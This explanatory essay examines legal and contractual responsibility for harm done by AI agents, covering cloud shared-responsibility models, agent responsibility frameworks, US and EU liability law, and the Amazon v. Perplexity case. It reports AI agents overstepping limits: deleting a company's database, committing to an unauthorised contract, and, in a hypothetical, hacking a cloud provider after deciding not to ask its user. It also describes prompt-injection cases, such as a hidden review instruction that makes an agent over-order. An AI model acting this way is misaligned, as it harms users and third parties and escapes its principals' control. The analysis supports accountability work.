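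Mandiant found no sign that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The accounts they entered did not require a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake said that under its shared responsibility model, customers were responsible for enforcing that step. Snowflake described the split fairly, but it had made enforcement difficult for customers. Users had to enrol themselves, and until that July administrators had no simple setting that required everyone to enrol.

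Most of the known costs fell on Snowflake's customers. AT&T reportedly paid a hacker about $370,000 to delete the records, and later agreed to a $177 million settlement, with $28 million for this theft and the rest for an unrelated one. People whose data was stolen also sued Snowflake.

From October 2024, Snowflake required the second login step by default for human users in new accounts. In December it announced a plan to end password-only logins in existing accounts.

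### How a customer's task becomes a default

Customers were responsible for the protection before each of these breaches, and afterwards the provider built it in for new machines or new accounts. Railway did much the same when it extended its deletion delay after the PocketOS incident. These are well-known failures, so they don't show how often providers fix bad defaults.

Snowflake took a few months to make a second login step the default for new accounts, while AWS took more than four years to go from offering the new metadata service to making it a default. AWS's customers had software that relied on the old version, whereas Snowflake's change broke nothing that was already running.

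A published division of tasks records what a provider accepts today, but it is poor evidence of who could do each task with the least effort. For example, thousands of AWS customers would each have had to change a setting that AWS could change for all of them.

Google has criticised the model for a similar reason and proposes "shared fate" instead. Its blog post *It's time for 'shared responsibility' to evolve. Here's why* argues that too rigid a boundary between provider and customer can leave it unclear who should watch for attacks, choose good settings or raise the alarm. Under shared fate, the provider gives customers secure default settings and ready-made configurations, and keeps helping after they have moved to the cloud.

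Google Cloud supports this by saying misconfiguration directly causes most cloud breaches, citing a Cloud Security Alliance report that lists it third among threats. That position can't show what causes most breaches, though the Capital One and Snowflake cases both fit the claim. Google also sells some of the products it recommends.

Shared fate offers less than its name suggests. Google connects customers with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, which can use data about a customer's security settings when they quote a price. That could reward careful customers, but the insurers, not Google, cover the insured loss. According to the blog post, customers remain "ultimately accountable for their risks". Shared fate may make customers less likely to choose a dangerous setting, but it doesn't oblige Google to pay for the data if an agent deletes a customer's database.

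### Versions written for agents

The most direct attempt to adapt the model is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released in June. It builds on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 control objectives, which are security goals that somebody has to meet. (Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) gave the count as 243 in May, spread over 18 areas of security.) The matrix distributes these objectives among five roles in the supply chain:

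- the cloud service provider
- the model provider
- the orchestrated service provider, roughly a company that supplies the means of combining models with other software
- the application provider
- the AI customer

The agent model then maps these assignments onto ten layers of an agent system to find gaps. A companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), groups the layers into three domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7); and governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10).

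The model also introduces an Agent Owner, who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The owner remains accountable even if the agent passes work to other agents. This gives an injured person someone to approach and stops a business from blaming a sub-agent it didn't know it was using. But an owner can be accountable for things it cannot control. PocketOS, the likely owner in this case, could explain why the agent held the token but could not make Railway's deletions reversible.

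The Alliance acknowledges that "cross-organizational tool use" raises problems beyond the scope of its older matrix. None of the five roles fits a site that an agent merely visits. A shop with no agreement with the deployer is not the deployer's cloud provider, and it supplies neither the model nor the application. Making the Agent Owner accountable for everything the agent does there still gives the shop no duty to prevent harm.

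CoSAI has a stricter rule, that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get a customer service chatbot to reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate. The application developer should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the data, and the business that deployed it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could see. All four can fail at once, so an investigation has to establish which protections failed and who must repair each one. PocketOS and Railway would have done better to start there than to argue over whose fault it was.

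However, CoSAI has trouble keeping to its own rule. For the most autonomous agents, it gives the agent platform and the application developer "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. Its eight kinds of party also don't include an outside website. The nearest is a data provider, which means a company that supplies or licenses datasets, not a forum where a stranger has posted a comment. When an agent retrieves a document, responsibility for that text falls on the customer, the application developer or both, depending on the type of service, and never on the site that published it.

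Two other documents from 2026 do mention outside services. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading model developers, includes merchants and host sites among those who share responsibility. But it says only that they may be able to detect what an agent is authorised to do, while it gives deployers a list of tasks that includes isolating agents, limiting their access and watching for unusual behaviour.

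OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that the person or organisation that deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". It also advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system should enforce its own spending threshold. This is good engineering advice, but the payment system often belongs to another company. For outside services, OpenAI suggests that deployers ask for past security audits before they start. A large business can ask its bank for these, but it can't realistically ask the owner of every page its agent opens.

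### Where the analogy breaks

A cloud customer chooses its provider before using the service, so it has time to read the documentation, compare contracts and configure the service. AWS can give its customers duties because they have signed its contract. But an agent may choose a website halfway through a task, and often no such contract covers the visit.

SiliconANGLE argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer of infrastructure, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. In the cloud, a customer's application runs on the provider's machines, so the two can agree where one's responsibility ends and the other's begins. An agent that books a trip, however, moves between companies' systems. The airline may be an AWS customer and the hotel a Microsoft customer, each with its own division of tasks, and nobody is responsible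 for making those divisions fit together.

Like the people who had booked cars in the PocketOS case, AT&T's subscribers were outsiders. They had not chosen Snowflake and could not have switched on its second login step. A division of tasks can help such people indirectly if the parties do their tasks, but it gives outsiders no right to enforce them.

The shared responsibility model also doesn't decide who compensates whom. CoSAI says this explicitly and leaves liability and remedies to the law, contracts and company policies. Capital One paid for failing at a task that was its responsibility as the customer, but AWS then changed its service. A court might use a published division of responsibilities as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Because cloud providers write these divisions themselves, they would then have helped set the standard they are judged by.

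### Dividing up one task

OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The bank may permit payments to that vendor, and the amount may be within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

Suppose the same agent also checks suppliers' bank details on their public websites before paying them. A cloud-style division of the work might look like this:

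| Party | Agreement with the deployer? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Yes | Keep other customers away from the machine the agent runs on |
| Model developer | Directly or through the agent provider | Train against planted instructions and publish known weaknesses |
| Agent provider | Yes | Protect stored credentials and pause when an action goes beyond the task |
| Deployer, as Agent Owner | Not applicable | Decide what the agent may read and pay, and answer for what it does |
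| Bank | Yes | Enforce the payment limit and keep a record |
| Document-signing service | Yes | Ask an authorised person before renewing |
| Supplier's public website | Not for the agent's visit | None assigned |

The table works well for the renewal. The agent provider should have made the agent pause, and if that failed, the document-signing service could have asked a manager to approve the contract. The bank could not have known that this payment differed from last year's. If the renewal goes through anyway, the company knows which two suppliers to question and which records to ask for.

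The shared responsibility model is much less help if a thief breaks into the supplier's website and replaces the bank details. The agent reads the new account number and sends $40,000 to the thief, while the supplier has delivered the goods and still wants to be paid. The page contains a false fact rather than a planted instruction that the model could resist, and the payment is within the bank's limit. Perhaps the deployer should have required a phone call before paying into a new account. The supplier should perhaps have secured its website, but it published the details for human visitors and never agreed to let an agent rely on them.

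## Who pays under existing law?

A published division of tasks does not determine who must compensate an injured person. That person needs a legal claim against a person or company, because current law treats an AI system as property and the agent itself cannot be sued, as Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026). Different areas of law allow claims against different people and companies.

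Suppose Nora, who lives in California, asks her agent to buy one coffee grinder for up to $150. The agent finds one at $150 but orders ten. The shop's tool for agents charges her saved card immediately, without giving her a chance to review the order, and the shop's terms make every sale final. Nora has spent $1,350 more than she meant to. She might claim against the shop, the agent provider or the model developer. If every claim fails, she bears the loss as the deployer.

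Courts have decided very few cases about agents' purchases, so this table is a rough prediction.

| Area of law | Whom a claim could reach | Who probably pays the $1,350 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The shop and the agent provider | Nora, because of both companies' terms |
| Agency law | The shop | Nora, unless the shop could see her spending limit |
| US rule on errors in automated sales | The shop | Nora, because her agent made the error |
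| Negligence | Any careless party | Nora, because she lost only money |
| US product liability | The agent provider, perhaps the model developer | Nora, because she lost only money |
| EU product liability | The agent provider, the model developer and some service operators | Nora, because she lost only money |
| EU right to cancel online purchases | The shop | The shop, if Nora lived in the EU and sent the grinders back |

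### Contract

Nora has agreed to the terms of the agent provider and the shop, but she has no contract with the model developer. Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule known as privity. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that privity keeps outsiders from relying on protections that other parties have agreed. Even if the developer promised the agent provider a reliable model, Nora could not enforce the promise.

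The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They thought contracts worked well for parties who can bargain. For example, a company that checks its agents' purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. Nora can't negotiate that with a shop, and her agent provider's terms probably leave her with nearly all the risk, as Cursor's do. The group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with the whole burden. Singapore's statutes limit such disclaimers, but the group left open how far a company should be able to protect itself by warning that agents are unpredictable.

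Nora could also argue that the order was a mistake. IMDA discusses a Singapore case from 2020, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange, Quoine, wanted to undo the trades. A party can usually escape a contract because of its own mistake only if the other side knew about it. Since programs had made the trades, most of the judges asked what the other side's programmer had known when writing the code. The programmer had known of no mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised an error.

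Nora would lose under the majority's test, because nobody at the shop knew about her agent's mistake. She would probably lose under the dissenting judge's test too, because an order for ten grinders is unusual but not absurd. But the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and IMDA treats it as an open question whether the same reasoning applies to AI agents.

If Nora lived in France, she could send the grinders back. EU consumer law gives people 14 days to cancel most online purchases without a reason, even if the shop's terms make sales final. She might have to pay the return postage. In effect, the EU already requires shops to provide an undo period, which applies whether the customer or the customer's agent made the mistake. It does not cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates, which are among the things people most often want agents to book.

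### Agency law

Agency law deals with people who act for others, such as an employee who orders supplies for a company. An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts can apply this law only by analogy. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects courts to ask whether the person or company behind the software authorised what it did.

Nora gave her agent actual authority to buy one grinder. The shop would rely on apparent authority, which exists when the principal (the person the agent acts for, here Nora) does something that leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent may act. Nora had connected the agent to her account and let it use her card, and the shop saw no sign of a limit. Knowingly keeping all ten grinders would also weaken her case, because accepting the benefit of an unauthorised purchase can count as approving it.

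A scoped token would give Nora useful evidence even if it had failed to stop the order. If the shop had issued a token with a $150 limit and then accepted a $1,500 order, it could hardly claim to have believed that the agent had permission.

Agency law may also make companies liable for their own software. After a Canadian airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. A shop whose chatbot wrongly told Nora's agent that she could return the grinders would be in a similar position, although the Canadian decision does not bind California courts.

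In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a company whose AI tools screen job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit reads this as a sign that AI vendors can be directly liable. The case only weakly supports a claim by Nora against her agent provider, because it concerns discrimination and the court has not yet decided whether Workday did anything wrong.

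### When a shop offers no chance to correct an error

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, contains a rule that seems to fit Nora's case. It covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, such as an ordinary online checkout. If the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the individual can cancel the transaction. To do so, he or she must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. The seller cannot remove this right through its terms.

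If Nora had typed "10" instead of "1" into the shop's order form, she could probably have sent the grinders back and recovered her $1,500. But her agent made the error, and the rule covers an error "made by the individual". The act distinguishes individuals from electronic agents, so on a plain reading it does not help her. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake and would face the same difficulties as Quoine.

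There is a reasonable argument, though, that the error counts as Nora's own. The act also lets a court treat what a person's electronic agent does as that person's own act, and the shop relies on this to say that Nora placed the order. If the order is hers, the error in it seems to be hers too. No reported decision appears to address this point. A court that cared about the rule's purpose might accept the argument, because the rule gives sellers a reason to let customers check their orders, and customers who use agents need that at least as much as other customers do.

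Even then, Nora's success would depend on how the shop had built its checkout. If a page had asked "Are you sure?" and the agent had clicked "yes", the shop could say that it had offered a chance to correct the error. Such a question does little to stop an agent, as the Hacker News commenter pointed out about PocketOS, so a confirmation step that no human sees could protect the shop while leaving the customer exposed.

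### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require a contract, so it could in principle be brought against any or all of the companies. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm that was not too remote. California imposes a broad duty of care. According to its Senate Judiciary Committee, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured people brought the harm on themselves.

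Nora's main problem is that she lost only money. US courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. One careless act can cause financial losses to spread almost without limit, and the court saw no good way to decide which of them a company should pay for. Courts make exceptions, such as when the parties have a special relationship, but a court would probably tell Nora to rely on her contracts.

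This rule matters for agents because much of the harm they do is financial. The car rental firms that lost bookings when PocketOS's database disappeared would have had the same difficulty suing Railway or Cursor. They might have argued that deleted records are damaged property, but US courts are divided on whether data counts as property.

The rule would not stop Nora if her agent had switched off her smart freezer to save electricity and ruined $500 of food, but she would need to show that someone had been careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its product. Calo thinks this can still push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in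 computer security.

A court may not always need to examine the model to find fault. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court might similarly infer that Nora's agent provider was at fault, since a careful assistant would not switch off a full freezer. Fault is harder to infer for the company that runs the freezer's online controls, because the controls carried out the agent's command.

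IMDA's paper tests negligence on a harder case. A user called Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The agent needs her details, which are in a document stored with a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the provider's servers, which causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything high-impact. Its written reasoning shows that it considered asking her but decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

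The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably cause harm. But it doubted that the agent provider was close enough to the cloud provider, or to the other customers, to owe them a duty, since the agent provider might then owe a duty to the whole world. The group also acknowledged that the developer, the agent provider and Alice might all have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody would be liable and the victims would bear their own losses.

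The paper also discusses the cloud provider's responsibility. The provider was a victim, but agents were actively using its systems, and the group wondered whether such companies have to guard against risks specific to agents, for instance with tests that keep automated visitors out. The answer might depend on whether the company knew about agents or wanted them, and it could change as agents become more common. On this view, a shop that offers a tool for agents bears more responsibility than a family hotel whose owners have never heard of them.

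Companies may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what an agent did. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the legal test is generally whether a company could foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. In IMDA's example, a trading agent unexpectedly steals from other people's accounts. Its deployer could have predicted financial losses, though not the theft itself. The group was less sure about Alice's case, since hacking is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes.

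### Dividing the fault

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (enacted as AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in a Stanford white paper, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

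AB 316 does not create a new duty or make anyone automatically liable. According to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. Under the law, the agent provider can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but it can say that the freezer company should have asked Nora to confirm. If the freezer company uses no AI itself, it can still blame her agent.

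Suppose a jury decides that the agent provider was 60% at fault for the spoiled food, the freezer company 30% and Nora 10%. Their shares of the $500 would be $300, $150 and $50. For financial losses like this, California lets the victim collect everything except her own share from any one defendant, so Nora could demand $450 from the agent provider, which would then have to recover $150 from the freezer company.

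Srinivasan (2026), writing as a law student at Berkeley, argues that AB 316 leaves too much unsettled when several companies' agents work together. Lawmakers could make each developer liable for the whole loss, divide it by fault, or presume that the lead agent's developer is mainly responsible. All three options assign the loss to agent developers, so they would not help decide what a freezer company or a shop owes.

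Nora would also have to prove that a confirmation request would have saved the food, but she might have approved it without reading it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares this uncertainty with medical malpractice, where nobody can know whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Some courts award such patients the whole loss multiplied by the chance of recovery that the doctor's mistake took away. If a request would have had a 70% chance of stopping the agent, the freezer company would be responsible for $350. This method would suit cases of missing safeguards well, because safeguards usually reduce a risk without removing it, but US courts have mostly limited it to medical cases.

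### Product liability in the United States

Manufacturers can be liable for defective products even to people who never did business with them. US law on this developed around physical goods, and Mukherjee and Chang quote an influential summary of it that defines products as "tangible personal property". Frankfurt Kurnit nevertheless expects plaintiffs to argue that agents are defective products, for example because they don't ask for human approval before high-stakes actions. A company might also be liable for failing to warn customers about an agent's limitations.

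If courts accept that an agent is a product, the maker's liability depends largely on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a cracked part, makes the maker liable however careful it was. For a design defect, courts generally ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that courts usually treat AI errors as design defects because the errors come from training. Herbosch would treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, making developers strictly liable for it.

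That would give Nora a better claim over the freezer but not over the grinders, because US product liability generally excludes purely financial loss as well. It also would not make the shop liable, because the shop's website is not the product that went wrong.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. Agents already on sale before then stay under the old rules, although a software update that substantially changes an agent can make it a new product.

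Software is a product under the directive, even when customers use it online. The agent provider counts as the manufacturer and is liable for defects whether or not it was careless. If the defect is in the model, which is a component of the agent, the injured person can also claim from the model developer, and either company may have to pay the full amount. Neither company can limit by contract what it owes the injured person, so a cap like Cursor's would not work. Warnings do not excuse a defective product, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

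Injured people also get help proving their claims. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions, and can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

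These rules are generous to victims but cover only some kinds of harm. Only natural persons can claim, so PocketOS would get nothing for its database. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. Nora would get nothing for the grinders, because purely financial loss does not count. If an agent deleted her family photos, she could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup existed. Compensation for her distress would depend on national law.

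Although the directive does not apply to "services as such", it does apply to a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer supplies the service or consents to its integration. The European Union gives the example of a service that controls the temperature of a smart fridge, so the freezer company's online controls would probably count as part of the freezer.

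A shop's website does not become a component of an AI agent that merely visits it, because a manufacturer does not consent to an integration just by making the connection technically possible. That might change if the agent provider presented the shop's checkout as a feature of its own product.

An operator can also be a manufacturer, because online software, such as a consumer storage service, is a product. When deciding whether such a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Many people now connect agents to their files, so a court might decide that users are entitled to expect a storage service to withstand an agent's mistake. No court has decided this yet, and a competitor's longer undo period would not be enough to prove a defect.

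The rule on third parties may matter most. If a defective agent ruined Nora's food and the freezer company's missing safeguard contributed, the agent provider would still owe her the full amount. Only her own fault could reduce it. The provider could then try to recover part of the money from the freezer company under the directive or national law. Nora would not have to work out which company's failure mattered more. That dispute would be between the two companies, which have lawyers and access to the records.

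### When a stranger's text misleads the agent

Suppose Nora's agent ordered ten grinders because a customer's review on the shop's site contained a hidden instruction to do so. The reviewer is to blame, but Nora will probably never find out who it was. She might say that the shop should have found and removed the review.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 would probably defeat that claim. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and deciding whether to remove a review is a typical publisher's decision. The hidden instruction is still information from someone else, even though the reviewer wrote it for software rather than for people.

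Section 230 does not cover everything the shop did. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. Their claim was about the company's own design, not what a user had posted. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that plaintiffs now make similar arguments against AI chatbots to avoid Section 230. Nora could complain that the shop charged her card without letting her check the order, because that would be a fault no matter who wrote the review.

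A claim that the shop should have labelled customers' text as untrusted is harder to classify. Courts could reasonably disagree about it, because labelling is part of the site's design but the harm still comes from the reviewer's words. Even if Nora got past Section 230, she would still need to show that the shop owed her a duty and overcome the rule against claims for purely financial loss. Repealing Section 230 would therefore help people like her less than it might seem.

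The shop would be in a weaker position if its own AI had summarised the reviews and repeated the instruction. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users could check them. A US court would apply different law, but a shop would struggle to describe its own summary as purely somebody else's information.

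### Must an agent reject false information?

An operator could also argue that the agent should not have accepted what it read. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) supports this with Promise Theory, which describes cooperation between independent people or machines. The theory starts from the premise that nobody can make promises on behalf of anyone else. A service can offer information, but the receiving agent chooses whether to accept it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle and concludes that if a tool misreports its results, the agent is responsible for rejecting them. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

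This makes sense for the planted review, since an agent can treat a stranger's instructions with suspicion. Burgess also suggests that whoever depends on a service should use several sources in case one fails. For example, an agent could compare the grinder's price at three shops.

Some information has only one source. Suppose an agent places a correct order, but the shop's tool wrongly reports that it failed, so the agent orders again. Only the shop knows that the first order went through. The agent has no basis for deciding which of these reports to reject, and if it rejected them all, it could never finish a purchase.

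The principle also applies to the service. Burgess writes that tools are downstream of an agent's requests and are therefore responsible for allowing access. By the same reasoning, Railway was responsible for accepting the command to delete PocketOS's data, and Nora's shop for accepting an order for ten grinders. Burgess avoids most of this result by saying that users accept the risk when they agree to a tool's terms, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. This argument depends on contracts that consumers rarely read and cannot negotiate. A court applying negligence law could find both the sender and the receiver of a request careless.

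### Whether the law needs to change

Herbosch thinks existing law should be adjusted rather than replaced. Developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm and can spread the cost through their prices, so they should bear most of the liability. Users should share liability when they knowingly take a risk, like a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. Nora knew much less than that doctor, so on this view the developer should bear most of the liability for the grinders.

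Lior also thinks that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy models when their choices contribute to the harm. By hosts, Lior means companies that run the models, not the websites that agents visit.

Most of IMDA's group thought courts could deal with many cases by adapting existing law, but that victims would struggle to prove their claims. Some members favoured strict liability, perhaps with one company paying the victim first and then recovering the money from the others. Others feared companies would face unlimited claims and that careful ones would be treated no better than careless ones. The group also considered a compromise: limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer sales, or capping the amount.

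Other writers see larger gaps. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. These gaps matter more if governments rely on the courts. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents.

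*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone owns them, much as medieval English law classified dogs. The company or agency behind a low-risk system, which the group compares to a Pomeranian, would have to correct the system's mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Nora's shopping agent would presumably count as low-risk, so the agent provider would have to refund her.

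These proposals mostly address whether developers, providers or users should pay. Stricter liability for the agent provider might get Nora her money back, but it would give the shop no direct reason to let customers check their agents' orders. She would also have to bring a claim, and $1,350 would not pay for an expert to examine how a model was trained. Members of IMDA's group suggested quicker and simpler ways to resolve consumers' disputes about AI, and record-keeping duties that would make fault easier to prove. But in California, Nora could have complete records of what went wrong and still lose, because the law does not generally require companies to protect her from purely financial loss.

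## What if the service never agreed to deal with the agent?

Nora's shop offered a tool for agents, so it had little reason to object when one used it. Many operators have never invited agents, and some have forbidden them. An agent may still come because one of the operator's customers sent it. It may also break in, making the operator a victim that must also protect its customers.

### Amazon's attempt to keep Comet out

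The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Browsers normally send every site a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the browser. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

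Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, but companies can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

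Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. Customers had let the Assistant use their accounts, but the court thought this made no difference because Amazon had refused. The court had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

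The injunction had little practical effect. The Ninth Circuit suspended it about a week later (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August.

### Why the user "accesses" Amazon

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit read "whoever" as a person, which in law includes a company. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon. The court then had to choose between Perplexity and the customer, and it chose the customer because of how Comet works:

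1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The customer's browser carries them out.

Only the browser communicates with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an AI browser, and it found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's position, called the decision "a win for user control".

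Under this reasoning, who is accessing Amazon depends largely on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, customers could make the same purchases with the same risk of mistakes, but a court might decide that Perplexity was accessing Amazon. An agent provider can therefore reduce its legal risk by moving the browser to the customer's computer, although this doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong thing.

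### What Amazon can still do

The decision is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether a more autonomous agent would change the result. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court considered who accesses Amazon rather than whether Perplexity had authorisation. The decision therefore did not overturn *Power Ventures*, and a platform can still use that case against a company whose own servers connect to the site.

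The case is also not over. The court judged only how likely Amazon was to win, and Amazon's two hacking claims continue in the district court, according to HaystackID. On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, FindLaw reports. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

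Amazon can also rely on its terms of service, as the court noted in a footnote. This approach worked for LinkedIn against hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn's site. LinkedIn failed to convince the Ninth Circuit that hiQ had broken the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

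However, the footnote refers to terms "for its users", which may leave Amazon's customers more exposed than Perplexity. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In the article's comments, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites can enforce any restriction they write, people could face serious legal trouble for visiting a site without checking its terms. But operators need a right to keep out hostile visitors, even though they will claim a broader right than they need.

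The court also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. Someone like Nora could still try to sue the agent provider, but she would face the same difficulties that already exist for such claims.

### Can a site answer for agents it cannot recognise?

An operator in Amazon's position might say it owes nothing to people who use agents. It asked the agent to stay away, but the provider hid the agent and the court refused to help. It seems unfair to hold a company responsible for visitors it can neither recognise nor turn away.

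The first half of this complaint is largely true, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed give a site no reliable way to recognise them. Suppose a law required shops to send a request to the customer's phone whenever an agent bought something. Amazon would break that law each time it failed to detect Perplexity's Assistant, even though Perplexity had declined to make the Assistant detectable. This duty is fair only if agents must identify themselves.

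The second half is weaker. The Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to serve Comet, so Amazon can still limit how fast an account makes requests, try to detect automated visitors and close accounts that break its terms. These measures may miss an agent that looks like Chrome or block an unusually fast human.

But many safeguards protect every visitor without identifying anyone. If a shop lets all its customers cancel an order within an hour, Nora can cancel nine of her ten grinders, and so can someone who typed "10" by mistake. Blocking duplicate charges and delaying deletions work the same way. So an operator that cannot recognise agents has a good excuse for not treating them specially, but not for leaving out protections that all its customers need.

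The Ninth Circuit's reasoning supports this. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, the visitor is someone Amazon has agreed to serve. It would be strange for Amazon to take payment for the order as the customer's, then treat it as a stranger's when the customer asks to cancel. But the court was interpreting a hacking law, so a court deciding a consumer's claim would not have to follow its reasoning.

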